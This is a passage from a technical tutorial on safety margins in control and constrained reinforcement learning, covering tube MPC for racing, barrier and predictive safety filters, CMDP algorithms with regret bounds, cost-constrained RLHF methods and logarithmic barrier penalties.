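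In a nonlinear system, no single matrix A + BK describes how errors die out, so Bongard and colleagues use contraction analysis, which tests whether a feedback rule can make any two nearby trajectories converge. The result depends on how one measures the distance between the trajectories. A control contraction metric measures this distance with a matrix that can vary with the state, chosen so that the distance shrinks at a guaranteed rate. They could not find a constant matrix that worked for the car, so theirs varies with forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn.

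Given such a metric, a single number σ describes the size of the tube:

dσ/dt = −(β − L)σ + f(x, u).

Here β is the rate of convergence, L corrects for disturbances whose effect varies with the state, and f bounds how fast model errors push the real car away from the plan. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the tank's r⁺ = 0.5r + 0.1, except that the added term depends on what the car is doing and is largest when cornering requires a lot of sideways grip. Each limit h(x, u) ≤ 0 becomes h(x, u) + cσ ≤ 0, where the constant c converts the size of the tube into the units of that limit. The controller has to predict only one extra state variable.

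The design allowed for an error of ±2.5% in the tyres' peak sideways force and for disturbing forces of up to 150 N. The controller planned 36 steps of 67 ms, or about 2.4 seconds ahead. Bongard and colleagues then simulated a lap of the Yas Marina circuit with larger errors than the design allowed for. They changed the tyre coefficients by 5% to reduce grip, and applied a constant force of 200 N both along and across the car.

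Without tightening, the controller overestimated its grip in sharp corners. It broke the limits on both acceleration and distance from the planned path, and its optimization problem often became infeasible. With tightening, there were no violations. The error term f also tended to be large where the untightened controller had failed and small elsewhere, so the margin was mostly where it was needed. However, the tightened controller followed the planned speed less closely, slowing down where stability was at risk.

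A second test halved the maximum force of the rear tyres along part of the first corner. With the untightened controller, the car entered the corner faster, with its tyres already saturated, then spun and did not recover. The tightened controller brought the car in more slowly and regained control.

The extra computation was small. The median solve time rose from 1.86 to 2.25 ms. The 99th percentile, which matters more for a controller that has to respond on time, fell from 3.81 to 3.46 ms because the untightened controller often ran into numerical trouble at its limits.

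These results are evidence that the margin works in practice, but they do not demonstrate the guarantee. The contraction condition held over the whole modelled range only at a low rate, so Bongard and colleagues checked it and calculated the rate along simulated trajectories and extreme manoeuvres. The metric comes from a simplified model with linear tyre curves. The controller is also allowed to exceed the limits on path deviation and acceleration at a penalty, which keeps the problem solvable but means those limits are not strictly guaranteed.

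Bongard and colleagues attribute the success beyond the design bounds to conservatism in the metric, meaning the tube was larger than the stated errors required. The extra room happened to cover a 5% loss of grip on this lap, but the method gives no measure of how much it would cover elsewhere. The controller used for comparison also had no margin, so the result does not show how many of the violations a simple fixed margin would have prevented.

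## Adding a margin to a filter that checks each action

The racing controller's margin is part of the optimization that plans the drive. A safety filter has to work with any task controller, including a learned policy that nobody fully understands, so its margin belongs in the rule it uses to accept or change each proposed action.

### How a barrier filter works

Suppose a cart on a rail must not cross a line at x_max. A task controller proposes a speed u, and in the filter's model the cart moves at exactly that speed, so dx/dt = u. The barrier function b(x) = x_max − x is the distance left. The filter permits an action only if b does not fall faster than α·b:

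db/dt ≥ −αb, which for the cart means u ≤ α(x_max − x).

With α = 2 per second, the cart may approach the line at up to 2 m/s when it is 1 m away and up to 0.2 m/s when it is 10 cm away. If the controller proposes a higher speed, the filter substitutes the highest permitted one. At worst, the distance shrinks as b(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so the cart stays short of the line if the model is exact.

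With several inputs, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, point out that this search is a quadratic program if the input enters the model linearly, so a computer can solve it quickly at every step. Finding a valid b is harder. For a cart with momentum, b cannot be just the distance to the line, because a fast cart close to the line cannot stop in time.

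### The overshoot under model error

Now let the real cart move at u + w, where the error w is at most w̄ in either direction. The unmodified filter then guarantees only

db/dt = −u − w ≥ −αb − w̄.

The right-hand side stays negative until b falls to −w̄/α, so the cart can cross the line by up to w̄/α, which is 0.05 m for w̄ = 0.1 m/s and α = 2. At that point the filter commands −0.1 m/s, but the error cancels the command and the cart stands still on the wrong side of the line. Like the settled tube size in the work of Lopez and colleagues, the overshoot is an error bound divided by the strength of the correction.

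The engineer can remove the overshoot by subtracting w̄ from the permitted speed:

u ≤ α(x_max − x) − w̄ = α[(x_max − w̄/α) − x].

The right-hand form is the original filter with the limit moved inward by w̄/α, so the two corrections are the same here, and an engineer who makes both corrects for the same error twice. With only one correction, a cart driven as hard as the filter allows settles 5 cm short of the line if there is no error, at the line if w stays at 0.1 m/s, and 10 cm short if w stays at −0.1 m/s.

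The two corrections differ if the size of the error varies. If the cart slips only on one stretch of the rail, the engineer can subtract a larger w̄ there and a smaller one elsewhere, while a fixed shift of the limit has to cover the worst stretch. In a general model, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, an error that enters with the input changes db/dt by at most ‖∇b·g‖w̄, where ∇b·g measures how strongly the input moves b. A robust barrier condition subtracts this amount:

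∇b·(f + gu) − ‖∇b·g‖w̄ ≥ −αb.

The correction also requires enough control authority for the filter to command −w̄ at the line. If the cart cannot reverse, a persistent positive error carries it over the line and keeps it moving, whatever the values of α and the margin. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) addresses limited inputs.

### Input-to-state safety

In earlier applications of barrier filters, small sensing errors let a vehicle cross the boundaries of a narrow lane, and delays caused collisions between flying robots. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) cite these cases in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* and say that engineers usually allowed some buffer but had no method for estimating how large it should be.

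Their answer uses input-to-state safety, a notion that *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) credits to Romdlony and Jayawardhana. A set is input-to-state safe if the system always stays within a slightly larger set, whose extra size depends on the largest disturbance and shrinks to zero with it. If the filter uses αb as above, the larger set extends to b = −ι/α, where ι is the most the disturbance can add to the rate at which b falls. For the cart, ι is w̄, which gives the overshoot derived above.

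Some controllers that are safe in the model lack this property. Kolathaya and Ames consider the system dx/dt = −x + x²u, where the state x must stay at or below 2. With zero input, the state decays and stays within the limit. But a disturbance of 1 added to the input at x = 2 makes dx/dt equal to 2, and the state then grows without bound. Adding −x² to the input guarantees that a disturbance of up to d never takes the state beyond 2 + d²/4, which is 2.25 for d = 1. This guarantee is loose, because with the added term only a disturbance above 4.5 could push the state past 2.

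Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, use a general version of this correction, which requires

db/dt ≥ −αb + ‖∇b·g‖²/ε₀

in the model without disturbances. The overshoot is then at most ε₀w̄²/(4α). An engineer can build this filter without knowing w̄, but needs w̄ to say how far the system may go past the limit. For the cart, the extra term lowers the permitted speed by 1/ε₀. Setting ε₀ = 10 lowers it by exactly 0.1 m/s and so removes the overshoot completely, although the formula still allows for 1.25 cm.

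Choosing a small ε₀ is a crude substitute for knowing the bound on the disturbance. In a simulated example, Alan and colleagues applied a disturbance that swung between −3 and 3. Without a margin, b would have settled at 1 if undisturbed, but the disturbance repeatedly pushed the state out of the safe set. Setting ε₀ = 0.1 kept the state inside but raised the resting value of b from 1 to 11. Since the disturbance never exceeds 3 in magnitude, ε₀ = 0.5 would have been enough, with b resting at 3.

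### Margins that grow near the boundary

The state can leave the safe set only by passing through b = 0, so the full margin is needed only there. Alan and colleagues make the filter tunable by replacing the constant ε₀ with a function ε(b) that does not decrease as b grows, so the subtracted term can be large near the boundary and smaller farther inside. They also used this design for a heavy truck's cruise control.

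Suppose the cart's filter subtracts 0.1·e^(−20b) from the permitted speed instead of a constant 0.1. At the line the filter still commands −0.1 m/s, so the guarantee is unchanged. But when there is no error, the cart settles 2.8 cm from the line instead of 5 cm, and at 20 cm the margin lowers the permitted speed by less than 0.2 cm/s.

The drawback is that the filter acts more abruptly. At the line, the permitted speed now changes by 4 m/s per metre instead of 2, as if α had doubled there. The growing margin therefore partly amounts to using a high α close to the limit and a lower one elsewhere. It also has the disadvantages of a high α, which appear once the filter acts at intervals on imperfect measurements.

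### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans a sequence of inputs at each step, so it does not need a barrier function for the whole safe set. The first input is as close as possible to the proposed action, and the predicted trajectory must satisfy the limits at every step and end in a terminal set, like the plan of a tube-based controller. If the proposed action can start such a sequence, the filter lets it through unchanged. The remaining inputs are a backup plan in case the task controller's next proposal is unsafe. Model predictive shielding is a simpler variant that simulates the proposed action followed by one fixed backup policy, such as full braking. If braking after the action would come too late, the filter uses the backup policy instead of the action.

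The engineer adds the margin to the backup plan by tightening the limits on its predicted states, as in tube-based control. Suppose a cart is travelling at 4 m/s and its brakes should slow it at 2 m/s², so it needs 4 m to stop. If worn brakes might deliver only 1.8 m/s², the cart could need 4.44 m, so the filter must intervene 44 cm earlier. At 2 m/s, the difference is only 11 cm.

Schoellig and colleagues compare both filters with reachability analysis, which computes in advance the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe.

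| Filter | Condition for permitting an action | Place of the margin | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | b does not fall too fast | The barrier condition | Finding a valid b |
| Predictive | A safe backup plan exists | The tightened limits in the plan | Solving an optimization problem at every step |
| Reachability | The next state is in the largest safe set | The disturbances assumed when computing the set | Computing time that grows exponentially with the number of state variables |

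### Errors from measurement and sampling

So far the filter has known the cart's position exactly and acted continuously. If the measured position can be wrong by up to ē, the filter may permit a speed that is too high by αē. The overshoot becomes

(w̄ + αē)/α = w̄/α + ē.

With ē = 2 cm, the cart needs a margin of 7 cm instead of 5 cm. Raising α shrinks the part of the margin due to model error but doesn't change the 2 cm. A delay makes the measurement out of date, so ē must also include the distance the system can travel during the delay.

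The time between commands also limits how large α can be. If the filter holds each command for a time Δt, the cart can travel αbΔt before the next one. If αΔt > 1, this is more than the distance left, b, and the cart can cross the line in one step even with a perfect model. At ten commands per second, α can therefore be at most 10, so w̄/α is at least 1 cm.

Curved limits add another error, because a system that holds its command during a step moves in a straight line instead of following the curve. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simple point robot that the resulting overshoot is at most μ/(αΔt), where μ is the largest error from treating b as linear over one step. For example, a robot driving at 1 m/s around the inside of a circular fence with a radius of 1 m drifts outward by about 5 mm in a step of 0.1 s. This drift is μ, so with α = 2 the robot can pass the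 fence line by up to about 2.5 cm. Steps of 0.01 s reduce this to 2.5 mm. Like the tube guarantee, the bound applies only at the times when the filter acts.

### Policies trained behind a filter

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. If a filter is active during training, the policy is not penalized for choosing forbidden actions, because the filter replaces them before they do harm. If performance also improves toward the limit, training favours policies that keep the system at the edge of what the filter permits. For example, a cart rewarded for closeness to the line will spend its time at that edge. A cautious human driver would seldom get there, so the same error in the filter would seldom matter.

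The danger is greater when the policy is trained on the real system, or in a simulator that differs from the filter's model. The policy can then also reach states where the filter allows actions it should block, and training will steer the policy toward those states if they bring more reward.

Yang and colleagues show that a policy can come to depend heavily on its filter. They trained policies to steer a simulated point robot around obstacles to a goal and tested each in 1,000 random environments. A policy trained with a barrier filter reached the goal in 98.8% of environments with the filter on, but in only 38.7% with it off. A policy trained without a filter reached the goal in 51.4%.

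They then added a penalty for proposing actions that violate the barrier condition or that the filter has to change. Success rose to 99.0% with the filter and 92.7% without it. The penalty makes the policy less dependent on the filter's corrections, but it is zero for every action that satisfies the condition. The policy can therefore still choose actions that only just satisfy it, so any margin has to come from the barrier condition itself.

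#### Theorems that assume a correct filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves the most favourable result about such training. If the filter is of the least restrictive kind and makes no errors, no policy violates the limit during training, and the best policy for the filtered system performs as well as the best safe policy. The paper recommends training and operating with the most permissive filter available.

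The most permissive filter for an uncertain model has no margin for error, and the policy is free to use every action it permits, including any that the model wrongly treats as safe. The engineer should therefore look for the most permissive filter that remains valid under every model error within the bound. The theorem then no longer guarantees the best possible performance, because this filter also blocks some actions that would have been safe.

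*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) optimizes a task controller and the filter's α together, using an exact linear model. It addresses a known problem with filters, in which the controller pushes toward a target through an obstacle, the filter holds it back, and the system comes to rest on the boundary. With several obstacles, three such resting points attracted nearby trajectories before training and none did afterwards. This helps safety as well as performance, because a system stuck on the boundary has no slack. But changing α also changes w̄/α, so the engineer has to recalculate the margin after training.

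When disturbances are random, the guarantee can be stated as a probability. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) requires the expected value of b after each step to be at least a fixed fraction of its current value, and bounds the chance of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. For example, if b starts at 0.5, its expected value never falls, and normally distributed disturbances change it with a standard deviation of 0.02 per step, then an earlier bound that uses only the range of b limits the chance of leaving the safe set within 100 steps to at most 55%, while the paper's bound limits it to about 10%.

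Both bounds assume that the condition holds on the real system, but the algorithm enforces it on a learned model, using a learned barrier function. The 10% therefore accounts for unfavorable disturbances but not for errors in the learned model or barrier function.

#### Tests with an imperfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested two filters on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and, in one of two tasks, pillars. The first filter simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy and checked that the car could come to a stop. This filter is valid for these tasks, and the car had no violations in five training runs per task. The second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether each state was safe, so only its results give some idea of what happens when a filter's model is wrong. The car did commit violations with this filter,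 but fewer than with either of two training methods that used no filter.

A learned filter can be least accurate on the very actions it has to judge. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, taught a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Nobody can write down a formula for b in this task, so they learned it from camera images and subtracted a small constant, ε, to cover learning errors. The usual training method tries only the actions of a cautious safety policy, so the learned b is unreliable for the task policy's actions, which the filter must judge. In a test with a scripted unsafe lift, a filter trained this way let the robot spill in 20% of trials.

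Nakamura and colleagues therefore took half of the training data from a task policy. In a further test with a learned task policy, the robot never spilled in 60 trials with the improved filter and lifted the bag in 80% of them. With a filter that switched abruptly to the safety policy, it also never spilled but lifted the bag in only 38%. Having no spills in 60 trials is still consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%, and the researchers state that their method has no formal guarantee. An engineer choosing ε for such a filter should measure the error on the task policy's actions.

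Yang and colleagues also tested their policies with random noise in the robot's motion, with a standard deviation of 20% of its maximum speed. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty still succeeded in 99.0% of environments with the filter on. This is encouraging, but independent noise largely averages out over many steps. The overshoot of w̄/α arises when the error stays in the same direction, as it does with a worn brake or a miscalibrated sensor, and zero-mean noise barely tests that case.

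## Setting a learning agent's cost limit below the true limit

A safety filter checks one action at a time, while the cost limit d of a CMDP applies to the expected total cost of an episode, one complete run of the task. The agent trains against the lowered limit d − m, where m is the margin, usually written as ε in research papers.

An agent can underestimate a policy's cost by misjudging either the cost of an action or the transition probabilities, which describe where actions lead. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, use a two-state system that shows the second error. Suppose a machine runs either slow or fast. Each step in the fast state earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the machine drops back to slow half the time. The slow state earns and costs nothing. There the agent can wait, which leads to the fast state half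 the time, or push, which leads there with an unknown probability θ. If it always pushes, its average cost per step is

θ/(θ + 0.5).

Suppose the cost limit is 0.55, the true θ is 0.75 and the agent's estimate of θ is 0.6. The agent calculates that pushing every time costs 0.545, so it pushes every time, but the true cost is 0.6. A margin of 0.03 lowers the agent's limit to 0.52, which allows it to push only about 42% of the time, and the true cost is then 0.547. As in the reactor example, the margin can be smaller than the original error in the cost estimate, here 0.055, because the cost of a policy that pushes less depends less on θ.

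Singh and colleagues show that a standard exploration method, which assumes the most favourable θ that the data allow, ends up pushing every time. They propose an algorithm that requires the costs to meet the limit under some model compatible with the data. This requirement is lenient and has no margin. The total cost above the limit can grow with the number of steps T, though no faster than about T^(2/3). At that rate, the average excess per step falls as T^(−1/3), so cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps.

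### Fixed and shrinking margins

A fixed margin suits an agent that trains once on a fixed dataset, because its estimates will not improve afterwards. If the agent keeps learning while it operates, a fixed margin becomes larger than necessary. The error of an average over k observations shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so the margin in episode k can be mₖ = a/√k for some constant a.

Over 10,000 episodes, the shrinking margins sum to about 200a, while a fixed margin of a sums to 10,000a. Theorists measure the effect on performance by regret, the total reward by which the agent falls short of the best policy that satisfies the true limit. A fixed margin that reduces reward makes regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes, K. With a shrinking margin, regret can grow only as √K, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

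### How much reward the margin can cost

Suppose the best policy costs 25, which is the limit, and the engineer also has a safe baseline policy that costs 5. The margin is 2, so the tightened limit is 23. Before each episode, the agent could draw lots and run the baseline with probability q and the best policy otherwise. The expected cost is then

25 − 20q,

which equals 23 for q = 0.1. This mixture gives up 10% of the difference in reward between the two policies. The best policy under the tightened limit is at least as good as the mixture, so the margin costs at most 10% of that difference. For a baseline with cost c₀, the general bound is

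loss ≤ [m/(d − c₀)] × (best reward − baseline reward).

Because policies can be mixed in this way, each further unit of margin reduces reward by at least as much as the one before. The multiplier λ therefore gives a lower bound of λm on the loss in reward.

The slack of the baseline, d − c₀, is in the denominator, so a baseline close to the limit is of little help:

| Baseline's cost | Its slack | Share of baseline needed for a margin of 2 |
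|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10% |
| 15 | 10 | 20% |
| 21 | 4 | 50% |
| 23 | 2 | 100% |
| 24 | 1 | No mixture meets the tightened limit |

An agent that learns from scratch with such a baseline must also estimate costs with an error smaller than the baseline's slack before it can safely try anything else. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data.

### OptPess-LP step by step

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, built these ideas into an algorithm called OptPess-LP. It applies to a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where the reward and the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. The agent knows neither these values nor the transition probabilities, but it does know a baseline policy and that policy's cost, c₀ < d. Before each episode, it does the following:

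1. It averages its past observations to estimate the reward, cost and transition probabilities of every action in every state at every step. An estimate based on N visits has a confidence radius of β = √(Z/N), where Z is a logarithmic factor that depends on the size of the problem and the accepted probability of failure, δ.
2. It raises each estimated cost by (1 + HS)β. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself, and HS covers errors in the transition probabilities, which could lead the agent to states where the rest of the episode costs up to H.
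3. It raises each estimated reward as well, by an even larger multiple of β, so that it has a reason to try actions it knows little about. Part of this bonus grows as 1/(d − c₀), to make up for the reward that the pessimistic costs might otherwise take away.
4. If the baseline's pessimistic cost is at least (d + c₀)/2, which is 15 in the example above, the agent runs the baseline for this episode. Otherwise it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most d and uses a linear program to find the one with the highest optimistic reward.

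The margin here is a policy's pessimistic cost minus its estimated cost. It is large for policies that lead to rarely visited states and small for those that lead to often visited ones. The margin for uncertain coefficients similarly depended on the decision.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy the agent runs has an expected cost above d in any episode. For large K, the regret is at most of order

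H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms also achieved regret of order √K, but let the total violation grow as √K too.

The constants are large enough to matter in practice. In a small problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, again with d = 25 and c₀ = 5, the factor 1 + HS is 501 and the radii add up over 50 steps. For the baseline's pessimistic cost to fall from its initial value to 15, every radius along its path must be about 0.0004. With δ = 0.05, the agent would have to repeat the baseline for more than 200 million episodes before trying anything else. An engineer can therefore learn from OptPess-LP how a margin should depend on data and on the baseline's slack, but would rarely want to use its formula to set the size of the margin.

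### DOPE+

Later algorithms use the same approach with less pessimism. DOPE+, introduced by Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also requires a known baseline and guarantees, with high probability, that no episode's expected cost exceeds the limit. It improves on the earlier DOPE algorithm in how it accounts for errors in the transition probabilities.

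DOPE assumes that a wrong transition could always change the cost of the remaining steps by up to H. But the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². This total is the sum of the variances contributed by the H steps, which therefore average at most H each. A typical step changes the expected total by about √H, not H. The main term of the allowance accordingly falls from 2H to 8√H times the transition error, and the regret bound falls by a factor of √H, to

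H^2.5·√(S²AK)/(d − c₀).

The improvement applies to long episodes and large amounts of data, because 8√H is smaller than 2H only for H above 16 and the new allowance has additional terms. In the worst case, any algorithm has regret of at least order H^1.5·√(SAK), even without a cost limit. If the baseline's slack is proportional to H, DOPE+'s regret bound is within a factor of about √S of this lower bound, so better estimates alone cannot reduce it much further.

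### Posterior sampling with a scheduled margin

If no safe baseline is known, the agent cannot guarantee that its first episodes are safe, but it can limit the total violation. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, handles this case by subtracting a shrinking margin from the limit. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) combines such a margin with posterior sampling.

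Their agent starts with a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities and updates it with each observation. Before every episode, it draws one model at random from this distribution and finds the policy that maximizes reward minus a weighted cost in that model. It then adjusts the weight on cost through

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + estimated cost + mₖ − d).

The weight rises whenever the estimated cost is above the tightened limit, d − mₖ, and falls when it is below. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the margin is

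mₖ = 5H^1.5·S√A/√k.

The regret bound follows from this margin and the mixing argument. The loss in each episode is at most mₖ/(d − c₀) times a reward difference of at most H. Summing 1/√k over K episodes gives about 2√K, so the total loss is of order H^2.5·S√(AK)/(d − c₀), which is the bound Kalagarla and colleagues prove.

In the small problem above, mₖ would exceed the slack of 20 for the first 3.9 million episodes. The tightened limit may then be impossible to meet, but the algorithm can still run because it only needs a weight on cost, not a policy that satisfies the limit. Kalagarla and colleagues report that the algorithm performs much better numerically than algorithms that rely on a known safe policy.

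| Algorithm | Regret, apart from constants and logarithms | Violation | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀) | None, with high probability | A safe baseline and its cost |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5·√(S²AK)/(d − c₀) | None, with high probability | A safe baseline and its cost |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀) | Total bounded, with high probability | A cost c₀ < d that some policy achieves |
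| Posterior sampling | H^2.5·√(S²AK)/(d − c₀), averaged over possible models | Total bounded, averaged over possible models | As above, and a distribution that covers the true model |

A bound on total violation still allows frequent violations, because episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it. For example, if an agent alternates between policies that cost 30 and 20 and the limit is 25, its total violation never exceeds 5, even though every second episode is over the limit. Yu and colleagues note that such oscillation occurs in practice. Where each violation does damage, an engineer should use the sum of only the positive violations, which is zero for the two algorithms with a baseline.

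### When the limit itself is uncertain

These algorithms take the limit d as given. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider an agent that must also estimate it, such as a car on unfamiliar roads or a doctor choosing doses of a new drug. At each step, the agent observes a noisy sample of the limit. Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the samples from the most recent fraction of episodes and calculates a confidence radius around that average. It can then use either the strict or the lenient end of that range as its limit.

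Over T episodes, the regret and the total violation are each at most of order √T with either choice. The strict version can still violate the constraint because it uses a pessimistic estimate of the limit but optimistic estimates of how well a policy meets the constraint. If the true limit may be 1 lower than estimated and the true cost 2 higher, the margin has to be 3 to cover both errors.

Zuo and He also argue that the strict version trades reward for fewer violations. Their theorems are consistent with this but do not prove it, because the theorems compare upper bounds. Zuo and He suggest blending the two ends of the range to adjust the trade-off, but they give no theorem for intermediate blends. The method needs a source of samples of the true limit, and providing one is often the hardest part.

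### Cost limits in training language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict the choices, and the language model then learns to write responses with a high predicted reward. If one score covers both helpfulness and harm, training can trade one for the other. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and trained a second model, the cost model, to score harm. The score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

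They first wrote the constraint for individual responses, requiring the cost of each to be at most 0. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this version is hard to solve with neural networks because it covers every possible response. Dai and colleagues instead required

average cost + m ≤ 0,

though their own symbol for the constant is d. A positive constant is a margin on the average. Training maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and adjusts λ according to whether the average is above or below the limit. They trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds, adding prompts from deliberate attacks on the model from the second round on. Human evaluators found the result both more helpful and less harmful than the original model.

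Safe RLHF gives no probability that the trained model really meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a rule for sizing the margin and a test at the end. Their method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into two sets. It trains on the first under the constraint

average cost + κ × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit,

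where κ depends on the required confidence and the number of samples. It then uses the second set to calculate an upper confidence bound on the trained model's average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns no solution, and the engineer can keep the original model.

The guarantee comes entirely from the test, which lets an unsafe model through with probability at most δ. The margin in training makes a pass likely. For δ = 0.1, a model whose true average cost was exactly at the limit would pass only about 10% of the time, so without a margin most training runs would be wasted. The margin is also generous. With 4,000 test prompts, the test adds about 0.02 standard deviations to the average, while the formula would require a training margin of about 0.7 standard deviations for batches of 64 responses, mainly to allow for the noise in a small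 batch.

Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 models passed the test and met the limit on a large held-out set. This is only just enough evidence that the failure rate is below the guaranteed 10%, because a method that fails 10% of the time would have no failures in 30 trials about 4% of the time.

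They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters once at each of five limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless on 46 prompts and less harmless on 29, a difference that could be due to chance. It judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. A stricter limit cannot raise the best attainable reward, so the gain in helpfulness probably reflects how well the two training runs went, and some of the gain in safety may too.

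More seriously, the margin covers sampling error in the cost model's scores but not errors in the cost model itself. If the cost model scores a kind of harmful response as harmless, collecting more prompts raises confidence in the test result without making the language model safer. HC-RLHF also leaves out the part of Safe RLHF's training that ties a score of 0 to the boundary between responses that people labelled safe and unsafe. The remaining training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the data equally well. A limit of 0 or −12 therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of harm, and an engineer would have to check it against human labels. The guarantee also assumes that users send prompts like those in the test, but people trying to get around the safeguards will not.

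Cost limits can also apply after training. LARA, a method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates a response.

### From the average to the tail

All these limits apply to average cost, so they only weakly limit the cost of a single episode. With d = 25, a policy can comply by incurring a cost of 25 in every episode, or a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 250 in the rest. If costs cannot be negative, an average of 25 guarantees only that at most 25% of episodes have a cost of 100 or more. Lowering the limit to 23 reduces this bound to 23%. A margin on the average is therefore a poor way to prevent rare disasters. The same problem arises with language models. If 90% of a model's responses score −2 and 10% score +15, the average is −0.3, which meets a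 limit of 0.

One remedy is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share of episodes. For the worst 10%, the first policy above has a CVaR of 25 and the second 250, so a limit of 25 on CVaR excludes the second. But only a tenth of the episodes then inform the estimate, so the sampling error is about three times as large, even if costs vary no more among the worst episodes than among the rest. The margin has to grow with that error.

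Stochastic dominance is a more demanding requirement, under which the new policy must be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train language models. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of sampled responses from both models and compares them rank by rank, from least to most harmful. It then requires the total improvement to reach a set amount. Engineers can give more weight to the most harmful responses, which brings the requirement closer to a limit on CVaR.

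However, RAD enforces a weaker constraint than dominance. It adds up the improvements at the ranks where the new model is better and counts the ranks where it is worse as zero. Suppose every response of the reference model costs 10, while the new model's responses cost 0 in 95% of cases and 100 in the other 5%. The total improvement is 9.5, and a model with no costs at all would score only 10, yet the new model's worst responses are ten times as costly as the reference model's. Only a weighting concentrated on the worst 5% would reveal this. In experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF with competitive helpfulness, including on a separate set of harmful requests. An engineer who uses RAD to guard against rare harms should still measure the worst responses directly.

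## Penalties that grow near the limit

A tightened set or a lowered cost limit stops the optimizer at a fixed line, while a barrier penalty stops it where a further gain no longer pays for the penalty. The usual form is the logarithmic barrier, which replaces the constrained problem with

minimize f(x) − η Σ log(−ĝᵢ(x)).

Here f is a loss, such as the reactor's output with its sign reversed, and the sum runs over all the constraints. Each −ĝᵢ(x) is the slack in constraint i, and its logarithm goes to minus infinity as x approaches that constraint's limit. The function b in a safety filter is also called a barrier, but it restricts actions instead of adding a term to the objective.

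### Charging before or after a violation

Many penalties are zero until the decision violates the constraint. Zeng and Zhang (2018) call these exterior penalties in *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* and point out that their minimizers often violate the constraint. Suppose the penalty on the reactor's set point x is ½(x − 420)² kg above 420 K. Each kelvin adds 2 kg of product, so the optimizer raises the set point until the penalty also rises by 2 kg per kelvin, which happens at 422 K. A penalty ten times as large brings the set point down to 420.2 K, but no penalty of this shape brings it to 420 K.

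A penalty proportional to the violation does better. If it is more than 2 kg per kelvin, the optimizer stops at exactly 420 K. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes a learning algorithm called P3O that uses such a penalty, whose rate has to exceed the constraint's multiplier. But even this penalty provides no margin, because the optimizer stops right at the limit.

With a logarithmic barrier, the solution stays inside the limit and moves toward it as the barrier's weight, η, shrinks. In Zeng and Zhang's example, the task is to minimize x while keeping it between 1 and 2. The solution is about 1.38 when η = 1, 1.09 when η = 0.1 and 1.01 when η = 0.01. Zeng and Zhang used the barrier to limit how much a policy changes in one update, but the mathematics is the same for a safety limit.

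### How much slack the barrier leaves

At the minimum of the penalized loss, the gradient is zero:

∇f(x) + Σ (η/slackᵢ) ∇ĝᵢ(x) = 0.

An ordinary constrained optimum satisfies the same equation with the multiplier λᵢ in place of η/slackᵢ. Matching the two gives

slackᵢ = η/λᵢ.

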